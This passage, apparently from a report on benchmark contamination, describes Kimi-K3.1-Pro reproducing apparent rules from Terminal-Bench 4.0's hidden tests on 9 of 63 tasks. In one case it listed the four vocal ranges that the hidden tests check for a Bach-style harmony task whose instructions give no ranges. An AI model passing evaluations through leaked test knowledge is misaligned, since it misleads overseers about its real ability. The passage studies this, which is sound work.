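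The evidence of leakage is more direct for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. While it was solving tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, its output included apparent rules from the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its instructions give no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions for that task, its list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check.
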